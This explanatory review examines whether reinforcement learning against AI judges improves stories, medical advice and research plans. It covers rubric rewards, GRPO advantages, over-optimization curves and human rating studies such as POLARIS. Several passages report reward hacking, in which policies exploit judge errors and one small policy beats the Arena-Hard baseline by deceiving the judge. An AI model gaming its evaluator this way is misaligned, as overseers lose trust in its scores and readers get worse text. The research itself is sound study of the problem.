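# Does reinforcement learning against an AI judge improve open-ended writing, advice and research reports?

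## How training against a judge works, and what would count as a real gain

Reinforcement learning against an AI judge trains language models on tasks that have no checkable answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A second language model, the judge, grades them, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method for stories and essays, medical and other advice, and long research reports. The judge's scores usually go up, but researchers disagree about whether people would also find the answers better. Some think the gains are real, others think the policy has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and others think answers improve only on the points in the judge's instructions.

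### Why essays and advice have no answer key

A program can check a sum or run code against tests, and developers use the results directly as rewards. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits this technique with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. No such check exists for an essay on grief or advice about a sore throat. Comparing the wording with a reference answer doesn't work either, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

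The older approach to this problem was human feedback. People chose the answer they preferred from each pair, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. This method requires many comparisons, and a preference does not record why the person preferred that answer. Reward models also learn incidental patterns in the data, such as a link between length and preference.

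With a judge, written instructions replace the comparisons. The developer describes what a good answer looks like, gives that description and the answer to be scored to an existing language model, and gets back a number. In the simplest version, the judge gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Much recent work instead uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often specific to a single prompt.

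The usual reference point is *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They had two OpenAI models write the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer. One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives most weight to applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and somewhat less to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A rubric like this partly restores an answer key, because the judge can check for specific content. A short story has much less specific content to check for, so the criteria have to describe qualities.

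Research reports are also expensive to grade. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), grading one report on a full rubric would take dozens of calls to a large model, so the developers trained a dedicated judge. This judge gives no credit for a requirement that the report only partly meets.

### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards* the policy is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each prompt it writes 16 answers, with enough randomness that they differ. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, reads each answer and returns a yes or no on every criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

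$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights in its formula and credits the answer with the absolute weight of each fault it avoids, which has the same effect.

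In this invented example of the arithmetic, a user asks, "I've had a sore throat for two days. Should I take the antibiotics left over from last year?" Answer A reads, "No. Most sore throats are viral, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. You won't need a doctor." Answer B reads, "No. Take paracetamol for the pain, drink plenty, and see a doctor if it isn't better in a week."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
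|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against the leftover antibiotics | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Explains that most sore throats are viral and that antibiotics do not act on viruses | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Suggests a way to ease the pain | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids telling the reader that no doctor will be needed | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59 | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 |

The policy learns from the comparison between answers to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, turns each reward into an advantage:

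$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy wrote two more answers about the sore throat: one meets all four criteria and earns 1.0, and the other is so evasive that it meets only the last criterion and earns 0.31. The mean is then 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.25. Answer A gets an advantage of −0.31, answer B +0.38, the complete answer +1.34 and the evasive one −1.41.

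The update applies each answer's advantage to every token, or word fragment, in that answer. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself, though Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left the penalty out because it brought no improvement. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 steps.

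GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small margin between answers can produce as large an advantage as a big one. If three of four answers earn the same reward and the other earns more, its advantage is 1.73 whether the margin is 0.8 or 0.02. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias toward prompts on which the answers barely differ in reward. With an AI judge, a margin of 0.02 may come only from a mistake on one optional criterion, and the policy then learns from that mistake as strongly as it would from a large margin. Work cited in *OR Else* (2026) shows that GRPO's standard objective can also favor longer answers, whether or not a judge provides the rewards.

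Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, that different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. On the sore-throat rubric, an answer that warns against the antibiotics but doesn't explain viruses or recommend paracetamol scores 0.66. So does an answer that explains viruses and recommends paracetamol but never warns against the antibiotics.

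The example can show both ways in which a reward may fail to match quality. If answer B also made the false claim that gargling with salt water kills strep bacteria overnight, its reward would stay at 0.76, because no criterion covers that claim. If it instead added that antibiotics "won't help here," a lenient judge might accept the remark as the missing explanation about viruses and raise the reward to 1.0. The first error comes from a gap in the rubric and the second from the judge, so better judging would fix only the second.

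### The gains that Rubrics as Rewards reported

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that has become the standard benchmark for medical advice. *Medmarks* (2026), an open-source suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the conversations are largely model-generated and that the median rubric has 11 criteria.

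Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a model does the grading. The standard grader is GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's grading to Google's AI Overviews with the same settings, sending GPT-4.1 one request per criterion. Anyone can check a grader against the 60,896 grades that physicians gave to 29,511 model answers. Those grades cover only the 34 criteria that many conversations share, not the tens of thousands that each apply to a single conversation.

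The best variant of *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy trained on a judge's single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at ICLR 2026. The gain is relative, not 31 points. It compares two policies that were both trained against a judge, though the rubric-trained policies also beat the untrained base model. In the best variant, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one rating. The weighted sum in the formula above did less well.

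A more serious problem is that gpt-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the evaluation. If the policy had learned to write in ways that this model overrates, its HealthBench score would have risen along with its reward. The evaluation criteria were new to the policy, which makes the result somewhat more convincing but doesn't rule this out.

Two of the paper's results depend less on the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, the gain over the overall-rating method was 7%. Learning to exploit the judge's preferences would not easily explain that gain, but choosing the right option is a different task from writing or advising. Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges on about 3,000 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a copy that another model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer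 more often when they had the rubric. This shows that rubrics help a judge detect deliberately added faults, but the faults a policy develops during 300 steps of training may be quite different.

### Over-optimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens when a language model trains against a reward model. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the study replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the language models then trained against the proxies.

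The proxy score kept climbing throughout. The gold score climbed with it for a while, leveled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the distance that the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The same formula returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, so a policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as it should ends up no better than it began, if the fit holds that far out. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the start did not: it acted much like stopping the run early.

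Researchers call this over-optimization. The gain can be real at one point in a training run and an artifact at another. Training reward rises in both stages, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The original experiment is now dated, and its gold standard was a large reward model rather than human judgment. Its proxies also differed from today's judges, which are general language models with written instructions. Liu and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge and smaller language models as training judges. The gold score again rose and then fell when the training judges scored answers without reasoning first. When the judges did reason first, the gold score stayed high, but the policies achieved this through what Liu and colleagues call adversarial outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses a large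 reward model as its gold standard. The shape of the curve is therefore well supported when the gold standard is a model, but these experiments don't show where the peak lies for human readers.

Reporting results from the best checkpoint makes the downturn hard to see. *HarnessRL* (2026), a study of rubric training across five kinds of open-ended task, reports each method at its best checkpoint on each evaluation set. *Autorubric* (2026) reports the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints, from a run whose training score itself began to decline after the third pass through the data. Choosing the best checkpoint is sensible when the aim is a good model, but it leaves out the results needed to tell whether longer training does harm.

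### Kinds of evidence, by distance from the reward

If the training reward cannot settle the matter, other measurements have to. They differ in how much they share with the reward.

| Evidence | Who grades | By what standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | The model that supplied the reward | The training rubric, or another one |
| Reference judge | A stronger or different model, or a panel | The training rubric |
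| Held-out criteria | Usually a model | Criteria that never entered the reward |
| Rubric-free comparison | A model | Which of two answers is better |
| Blinded human rating | People who do not know which model wrote what | Their own judgment, or set questions |
| Results in use | Events | Whether the answer did its job |

A higher score from the training judge on new prompts shows that the policy has not merely memorized the old ones. It can't reveal the judge's errors, because the same judge grades the test. Researchers often swap graders, so readers have to check whether the training judge also graded each benchmark. WritingBench covers six domains of writing and includes requirements for style, format and length. *WritingBench* (2025) provides its own grader, a critic model fine-tuned on 50,000 examples that scores each criterion from 1 to 10. *HarnessRL* graded WritingBench with its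 training judge instead. It discloses this and treats only its other four benchmarks as a test of whether the gains extend beyond the reward.

A reference judge isolates the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues regraded their policies with a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They kept the prompts, answers, rubrics and weights the same, so any gap between the two rewards had to come from the judging. But a second judge using the same rubric also misses whatever the rubric omits, and it may share the first judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth."

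Held-out criteria are used to check whether a policy has improved in general or only on the list it trained on. HealthBench serves this purpose for policies trained on other medical rubrics. A gain there rules out fitting to the training rubrics alone, but it could still reflect a slant that both lists share. Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench and their training rubrics both put most of their weight on what an answer contains and little on what it should leave out.

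In rubric-free comparison, a judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each against a list of criteria. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties usually counting half. The best-known example is Arena-Hard. Its second version consists of 500 difficult requests from real users and 250 creative-writing requests, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). GPT-4.1 is the default judge, and it compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which for creative writing is Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge still receives instructions to write its own answer first and then weigh helpfulness, relevance and conciseness; *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reproduces the prompt.

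This kind of comparison can reveal padding or a false claim that no criterion mentioned. But it is still subject to the biases of model judges, which Wolfe says include favoring longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own output. Liu and colleagues trained a small policy that beats the Arena-Hard baseline by deceiving the judge. Papers on rubric training often report results on several of these benchmarks together, as *RISE-RL* (2026) does with HealthBench, WritingBench and Arena-Hard. Good scores on all three are less independent than they look, because a language model grades each benchmark.

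Only human raters can show that training has made a model's output better for people. How well a model can substitute for them depends on the task. For stories, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that the best off-the-shelf judge agreed with human preferences 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human ratings should be blinded because raters who know which model is new may favor it. Even blinded raters can miss problems. A rater without medical training can tell whether advice is clear but will often miss a wrong dose, and a rater who never opens a report's sources may like it because it is fluent. A few studies have had people rate stories, research plans and reports from models trained against a judge.

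A measure closer to the training reward can be stronger evidence than one further from it. Careful criteria written by physicians and applied by an accurate grader may be a better test of the safety of medical advice than the impressions of fifty hurried laypeople. A loss on one measure also doesn't cancel a gain on another. A policy can satisfy more of its rubric, with a reference judge agreeing on every point, and still lose a comparison made without the rubric because the added material made the answer longer and less accurate.

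The measure of improvement furthest removed from the judge's reward is what happens after people use the text, such as whether a person with a sore throat saw a doctor in time, whether a research plan led to an experiment that worked, or whether a decision based on a report turned out well. A judge's bias can't inflate these outcomes. But they take time to appear and depend on much besides the text, so a fair test would have to randomly assign people to answers from the base model or the trained one and wait for the outcomes.

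## Evidence that readers prefer stories from judge-trained models

In four studies from 2025 and 2026, people rated a model's creative writing before and after reinforcement learning against an AI judge. In all four, they rated the writing higher after training. The texts were mostly stories, though one study used short Chinese greetings. The most detailed study tested POLARIS, a method that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind developed to teach small models to write long stories.

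### How POLARIS trains a model on stories

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They bought 100 short-story anthologies and selected 1,388 stories by 431 authors, none longer than 4,000 words. For each story, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt that might have produced it. Gemini 3 Flash also served as the judge during training.

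The judge scores every story with one rubric, called Story Quality. A story can earn up to 100 points for six strengths, including narrative arc, character depth and a distinctive voice, and lose up to 151 for ten faults, such as contradictions, stock phrases and over-explanation. The judge may add or subtract up to 8 more points for something the rubric doesn't cover, and it must quote the story to support its scores. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader, published stories averaged 68.7 and stories by the untrained Qwen3.5-9B averaged 18.5.

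Under earlier versions of the reward, models trained toward the six strengths began to write purple prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for it. Very short stories also scored too well, because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults. For short stories, the final reward therefore falls with the square root of length, so a story at half the target length keeps about 71% of its reward. Ordinary code, not the judge, checks for repetition, wrong length and nearly empty answers. A story that repeats itself badly enough loses all the credit the judge gave it.

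The other unusual feature is a human story in every group. For each prompt the policy writes five stories, and the published story joins them as a sixth. The judge scores all six, but only the five model-written stories determine the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The published story, with reward $r^*$, gets the advantage

$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the policy's stories average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the published story earns 0.6. Its advantage is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the update makes the author's own wording more probable. The purpose is to keep a strong example in the group when the policy's own stories score so alike that they offer little to learn from. The whole run took 160 steps and about two days on four GPUs, and it cost just under $500, of which the judge accounted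 for about $60.

The policy also learned from published fiction, so the judge's reward may not explain the whole improvement. Rajendhran and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same data. One used ordinary GRPO with no human story in the group, and its Story Quality score rose from 18.5 to 49.7. POLARIS-9B, the full version, reached 52.1. The other was trained to reproduce the published stories directly (supervised fine-tuning), and its score fell to −60.6. On this measure, the judge's reward alone produced 31.2 of the 33.6 points gained. Each model comes from a single training run, so the remaining 2.4 points could be chance.

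Models other than the training judge graded most of the tests. GPT-5.4 gave POLARIS-9B a score of 70.3 on EQ-Bench Creative, a benchmark of creative-writing prompts, compared with 59.2 for the base model. When graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from the same company as the training judge, POLARIS-9B improved from 67.1 to 81.2 on LongBench-Write and from 6.8 to 7.9 out of 10 on the literature part of WritingBench. On WritingBench, its plot development score rose from 6.4 to 8.6, but its poetry score fell from 7.5 to 7.0.

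### What two blinded raters preferred

For the human study, Rajendhran and colleagues recruited four freelancers through Upwork and kept two after a screening round. Both were native English speakers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing. They rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The base model, POLARIS-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B had each written one text for each of 20 prompts. The raters read each text separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the win rates from those scores.

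Two raters and 20 prompts make 40 comparisons between any two models, so each comparison is worth 2.5 percentage points.

| POLARIS-9B against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (base model) | 23 | 8 | 9 | 67.5% | 55–80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 51.2% | 41–61% |

The interval for the comparison with the base model runs from a slight preference for the trained model to a strong one. Rajendhran and colleagues computed it by resampling the prompts, so it accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of the two raters. The untrained 27B model also beat the 9B model 67.5% of the time, so for these raters the training helped about as much as tripling the model's size.

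The raters often disagreed. Their scores for the same text differed by 1.13 points on average, and their weighted kappa was 0.364, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One ghost story by POLARIS-9B got a 4 from the first rater, who called it "deeply creative," and a 1 from the second, who wrote, "Just bizarre. Not scary. Not a ghost story." The automatic grader gave it 83 out of 100. A wedding speech got a 5 from one rater and a 2 from the other, and the automatic grader gave it 95.

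The test included writing other than fiction, such as the wedding speech. Twelve of the 20 prompts came from LongBench-Write, which covers many kinds of long writing. One asked for the research background to a study of an online supermarket's management system, and both raters gave POLARIS-9B's answer a 5. Because the model had trained only on stories, the mix of prompts makes the result somewhat stronger evidence of general improvement, but it leaves even fewer comparisons on stories themselves.

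Raters repeatedly made two complaints about POLARIS-9B's stories. They found the language too heavy, with too much jargon and too many strained effects, and they found details that contradicted each other or transitions they couldn't follow. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that the base model already had both faults, so training probably didn't cause the heavy language, despite what happened in the earlier versions. On a 20-point scale where higher is worse, GPT-5.4 gave the base model 15.5 for purple prose, POLARIS-9B 14.5 and its own stories 6.8. Coherence, where higher is better, rose from 7.7 for the base model to 11.9 for POLARIS-9B, compared with 17.2 for GPT-5.4's own stories. Training seems to have reduced the incoherence but done little about the purple prose, even with a specific penalty for it.

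### The judge's ratings imply a larger gain

Rajendhran and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash compare texts in pairs, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On 45 new prompts from the anthologies, POLARIS-9B was rated 1419 and the base model 1086. The usual Elo formula turns that difference into an expected win rate:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1419-1086)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.8325}} \approx 0.87$$

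The training judge's ratings thus imply that POLARIS-9B would beat its base model 87% of the time. That is about 20 percentage points higher than the win rate among human readers, and above the top of the interval for that rate. Overfitting to the judge would produce a gap like this, but so could several differences between the two tests.

The 45 prompts used with the judge came from the same kind of source as the training data, on which POLARIS-9B should do best, while the human raters saw prompts from outside benchmarks. The Elo ratings also combine verdicts on 11 separate qualities with a measure of length, so they don't show which text the judge preferred overall.

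The human raters scored each story separately on a five-point scale, which also pulls the win rate toward 50%. This method produces more ties than asking which of two stories is better, and inconsistent scoring hides some real differences. Eight of the 40 comparisons were ties, each counted as half a win. Without them, POLARIS-9B won 23 of 32, or 72%. Side-by-side comparisons might have shown a larger gain.

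A fairer comparison uses EQ-Bench Creative, which supplied the other eight prompts in the human study. There the Gemini 3 Flash ratings imply a win rate of about 86%. Rajendhran and colleagues repeated this test on five of the models with Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, as the judge. It ranked POLARIS-9B second, as Gemini 3 Flash had, and its ratings imply a win rate of about 80% over the base model. Even with this judge, which had no part in the training, the gain is larger than the human raters found, but the figure is at the edge of their interval. Some of the training judge's preference for POLARIS-9B may be specific to that judge, but the study is too small to estimate how much.

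Rajendhran and colleagues argue that the Elo results do not come from a judge favoring its own writing, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS-9B. This does not rule out that POLARIS-9B ranked higher because it had spent 160 steps learning what Gemini 3 Flash rewards. The same ratings put GPT-5.4 at 1574 and the published stories at 1464, which implies that the judge would prefer GPT-5.4's stories to the published ones about 65% of the time. That implied win rate, which the human raters did not test, is a reason to be careful with the judge's scale.

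### Weaker judges and judges that learn from people

POLARIS used a judge much more capable than its policy, so the policy may simply have learned the stronger model's taste. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by training Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge.

The idea rests on what they call the generation-verification gap, meaning that a model may be able to recognize a better story than it can usually write. To test this, they had the model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and pick a winner. GPT-5.2 rated the winners above single, unselected stories more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. Because GPT-5.2 was the judge of quality, the experiment shows that the small model's choices tend to agree with a larger model's, but not whether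 readers agree with either.

In training, the judge compares eight stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. A new criterion enters every 100 steps and gets half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. The 100-step interval came from a test in which models trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. Their stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality, as judged by a model, peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to keep the policy from over-optimizing the old one.

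In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Each annotator compared 500 pairs, in random order, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently picked the trained model 70.5% of the time, regardless of the stories, they would have agreed on only about 38% (0.705³ + 0.295³). They were evidently responding to the same differences between the stories, which makes this result much firmer than the one from POLARIS.

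The model judges also came close to the human figure here. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model 73.9% of the time on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts. On another benchmark, three judges from different companies preferred it between 59% and 69% of the time. The large gap that appeared in POLARIS does not appear in these results.

But the human result applies only to the full method, not to judge rewards in general. When Motwani and colleagues trained the same model with a fixed rubric and ordinary scores, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward climbed steadily while the win rate over the base model settled at 57.5% on FictionBench. The stories from that run repeated more phrases, and some contained stray words in other languages. The full method also did not make the small model a strong writer. As judged by GPT-5.2, it won only 40% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter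 model from the same family, up from 12% before training.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, a storytelling study from the Chinese company Alibaba, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead trained the judge to match human preferences. Their judge, a reward model, writes an analysis of two story continuations before choosing between them. They trained it on more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had labeled, along with pairs on which several large models agreed. On 500 new pairs, it matched the screenwriters' choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that outputs only a number.

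The model had 72 billion parameters and had already been trained on a large amount of fiction. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the continuations it wrote after reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons and those it wrote before in 17.5%, with the rest tied. If ties count as half a win, as in POLARIS, the win rate is about 77%. The win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 67%.

Li and colleagues also repeated the training with the conventional reward model in place of their own, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The policy trained with their own reward model won 62.7% of the comparisons between the two. This suggests that the gains are real, because a judge closer to human taste would not be expected to yield stories that people like better if reinforcement learning mostly taught policies to exploit their judges. The study is also partly a case of learning from human feedback,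 since screenwriters' preferences shaped the reward.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Almost any extra training on a genre might improve a small model's attempts at it, so it is useful to compare a judge-trained model with one that has imitated good examples, as well as with the untrained model. Li and colleagues did this by starting from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, so the 72.4% reflects a gain beyond imitation.

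*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese greetings, gives the clearest breakdown. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write messages for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. Their judge scores each greeting 1 for good or 0 for bad. To improve the judge's instructions, they had one model write bad greetings that were hard to recognize as bad, had the judge try to catch them, and had a third model analyze the judge's mistakes.

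Trained evaluators, who were interns and full-time employees, then scored greetings from 1 to 3 on language, creativity, emotional effect, cultural fit and content. The study's "excellence rate" is the share of greetings with a weighted average of at least 2, which is only the middle of the scale.

| Model | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 57.6% | 53.8% |
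| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Reinforcement learning against the judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 90.2% |

Judge training raised the model from just over 50% to well over 90%, the largest improvement in any of the four studies, but imitation alone produced most of that gain. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 5.0 points on common occasions and 6.2 on the others. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning didn't help.

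Wei and colleagues also report the training judge's verdicts on the same models, which allows a direct check for over-optimization. The judge approved 96.6% of the trained model's greetings for common occasions, compared with 95.0% for the human evaluators. For other greetings, the rates were 93.4% and 92.4%. At this point in training, the policy had found hardly any way to win the judge's approval without people's. However, greetings are short and conventional, so they give a policy far fewer ways than a long story does to raise a judge's score without pleasing readers. The pass mark is also in the middle of the scale, so approval rates can't separate good greetings from excellent ones.

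| Study | Judge that supplied the reward | Human evidence | Result against the model before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | 2 raters, 20 prompts | 67.5% win rate |
| Motwani and colleagues | Frozen copy of the policy | 3 raters, 500 pairs each | 70.5% win rate |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model that learned partly from screenwriters | Comparisons on 300 prompts | About 77% win rate, ties counting half |
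| Wei and colleagues | Model giving 1 or 0 | Ratings on five qualities | 57.6% to 95.0% acceptable on common occasions |

The win rates do not rank the methods, because the tasks, starting models and raters all differ. The important result is the consistency of the gains across such different judges. In every case, however, the method's developers also ran the human test, and they tested the version they considered finished. Human raters did not see the failed or abandoned versions, such as the early POLARIS models, which wrote purple prose.

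### LongWriter-Zero's last place

LongWriter-Zero is the main counterexample among writing models. Its developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to write texts of more than 10,000 words, using separate learned rewards for length, quality and formatting. They reported good results on their own benchmarks, including LongBench-Write with GPT-4o as the judge. In Rajendhran and colleagues' in-domain Elo ranking, the model came last of 15, behind models a quarter of its size. Its Story Quality score was −27.1.

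The reason is plain from the texts. In a typical story from that test, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier lines. The model also wrote about 10,000 words regardless of the length requested. When a prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it typically wrote about 11,000. A simple program can measure both faults, so no judge is needed to find them.

LongWriter-Zero's last place doesn't prove that reinforcement learning made it worse, because the ranking leaves out the model it started from and no human raters compared the two. Rajendhran and colleagues also note that its training prompts were of a different kind and that they used a different judge from the one its developers used. On WritingBench and LongBench-Write, its answers ran to about 3,000 words and were far less repetitive, but it still scored below the untrained Qwen3.5-9B.

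The comparison with POLARIS-9B suggests that the parts of the reward other than the judge's score also matter. The POLARIS reward penalizes repeated phrases and lines, as well as stories that run far past the requested length. POLARIS-9B hardly repeats itself, but it writes too little when asked for long stories, averaging 72% of the requested length on prompts that ask for 8,000 to 12,000 words.

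## Evidence that judge-trained models write better research plans and reports

Research plans and reports are harder to rate than fiction, because a plan has to lead to a good experiment and a report has to be true. Fewer people have rated them, too. In one large study, experts compared research plans written by the same model before and after training against a judge. For long reports, the evidence comes mostly from ratings by other language models.

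### Turning published papers into rewards

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. The user states a goal and its constraints, and the model proposes a method and experiments. Testing every plan by carrying it out would be too slow and expensive, so the researchers took their criteria for grading plans from published papers.

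Meta's Llama-4-Maverick picked out up to three new ideas from each paper. For each idea, it wrote a reference plan, 15 rubric items and a research goal describing the problem the paper's authors faced. Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet then kept the best ten items for each goal and the best goal for each paper. The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the field's main conferences. Goel and colleagues built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and trained a separate model on each set.

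One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Both the goal and the rubric require the method to be fully automatic and work for a large number of tools. The rubric also has requirements that aren't in the goal. For example, the method should decide when to stop rewriting a document so that it doesn't overfit, and it should try out each tool in varied ways.

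The policy sees only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the same model from before training, sees the plan, the rubric and the reference plan. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, because local models graded too leniently without this step. For each rubric item it then names any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines require that this part

- cover the whole criterion,
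- give specific detail,
- have no overlooked flaws,
- justify its choices,
- avoid needless cost and effort,
- raise no ethical problems, and
- agree with the rest of the plan.

An item counts as satisfied only if the judge finds no violation. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{format violation}]$$

where the last term is 1 if the plan runs past 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items earns 0.7, and the same plan at 751 words earns −0.3. Training used GRPO with eight plans per goal.

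### Why a hidden rubric makes judging easier

As in the story training by Motwani and colleagues, the judge and the policy start as the same model, so the method depends on the model judging better than it writes. Goel and colleagues make judging easier by giving the judge information from the finished paper. To write a good plan for the documentation problem, the policy has to think of a stopping rule unprompted, while the judge only has to check whether the plan contains one.

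Hiding the rubric from the policy also matters. With access to it, the policy might earn a high reward by addressing each item in turn, without learning to anticipate requirements that the goal doesn't state.

Goel and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans on goals kept out of training.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Rubric items satisfied |
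|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Trained against a copy of itself | 21.7% |
| The same, but the judge has no reference plan | 20.0% |
| Trained against the 30B judge, with a penalty for drifting from the start | 23.3% |
| Trained against the 30B judge, without that penalty | 29.7% |
| 30B judge with the general guidelines but no goal-specific rubric | 20.9% |
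| 30B judge with the goal-specific rubric but no guidelines | 19.8% |

Training with even the 4B judge nearly doubled the score, which supports the view that a model can use a hidden rubric to improve a copy of itself. Training with the 30B judge did slightly better under the same drift penalty, but those runs also lasted twice as long. Fine-tuning a model to imitate the reference plans failed badly. The model copied their style, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The reference plans themselves satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items.

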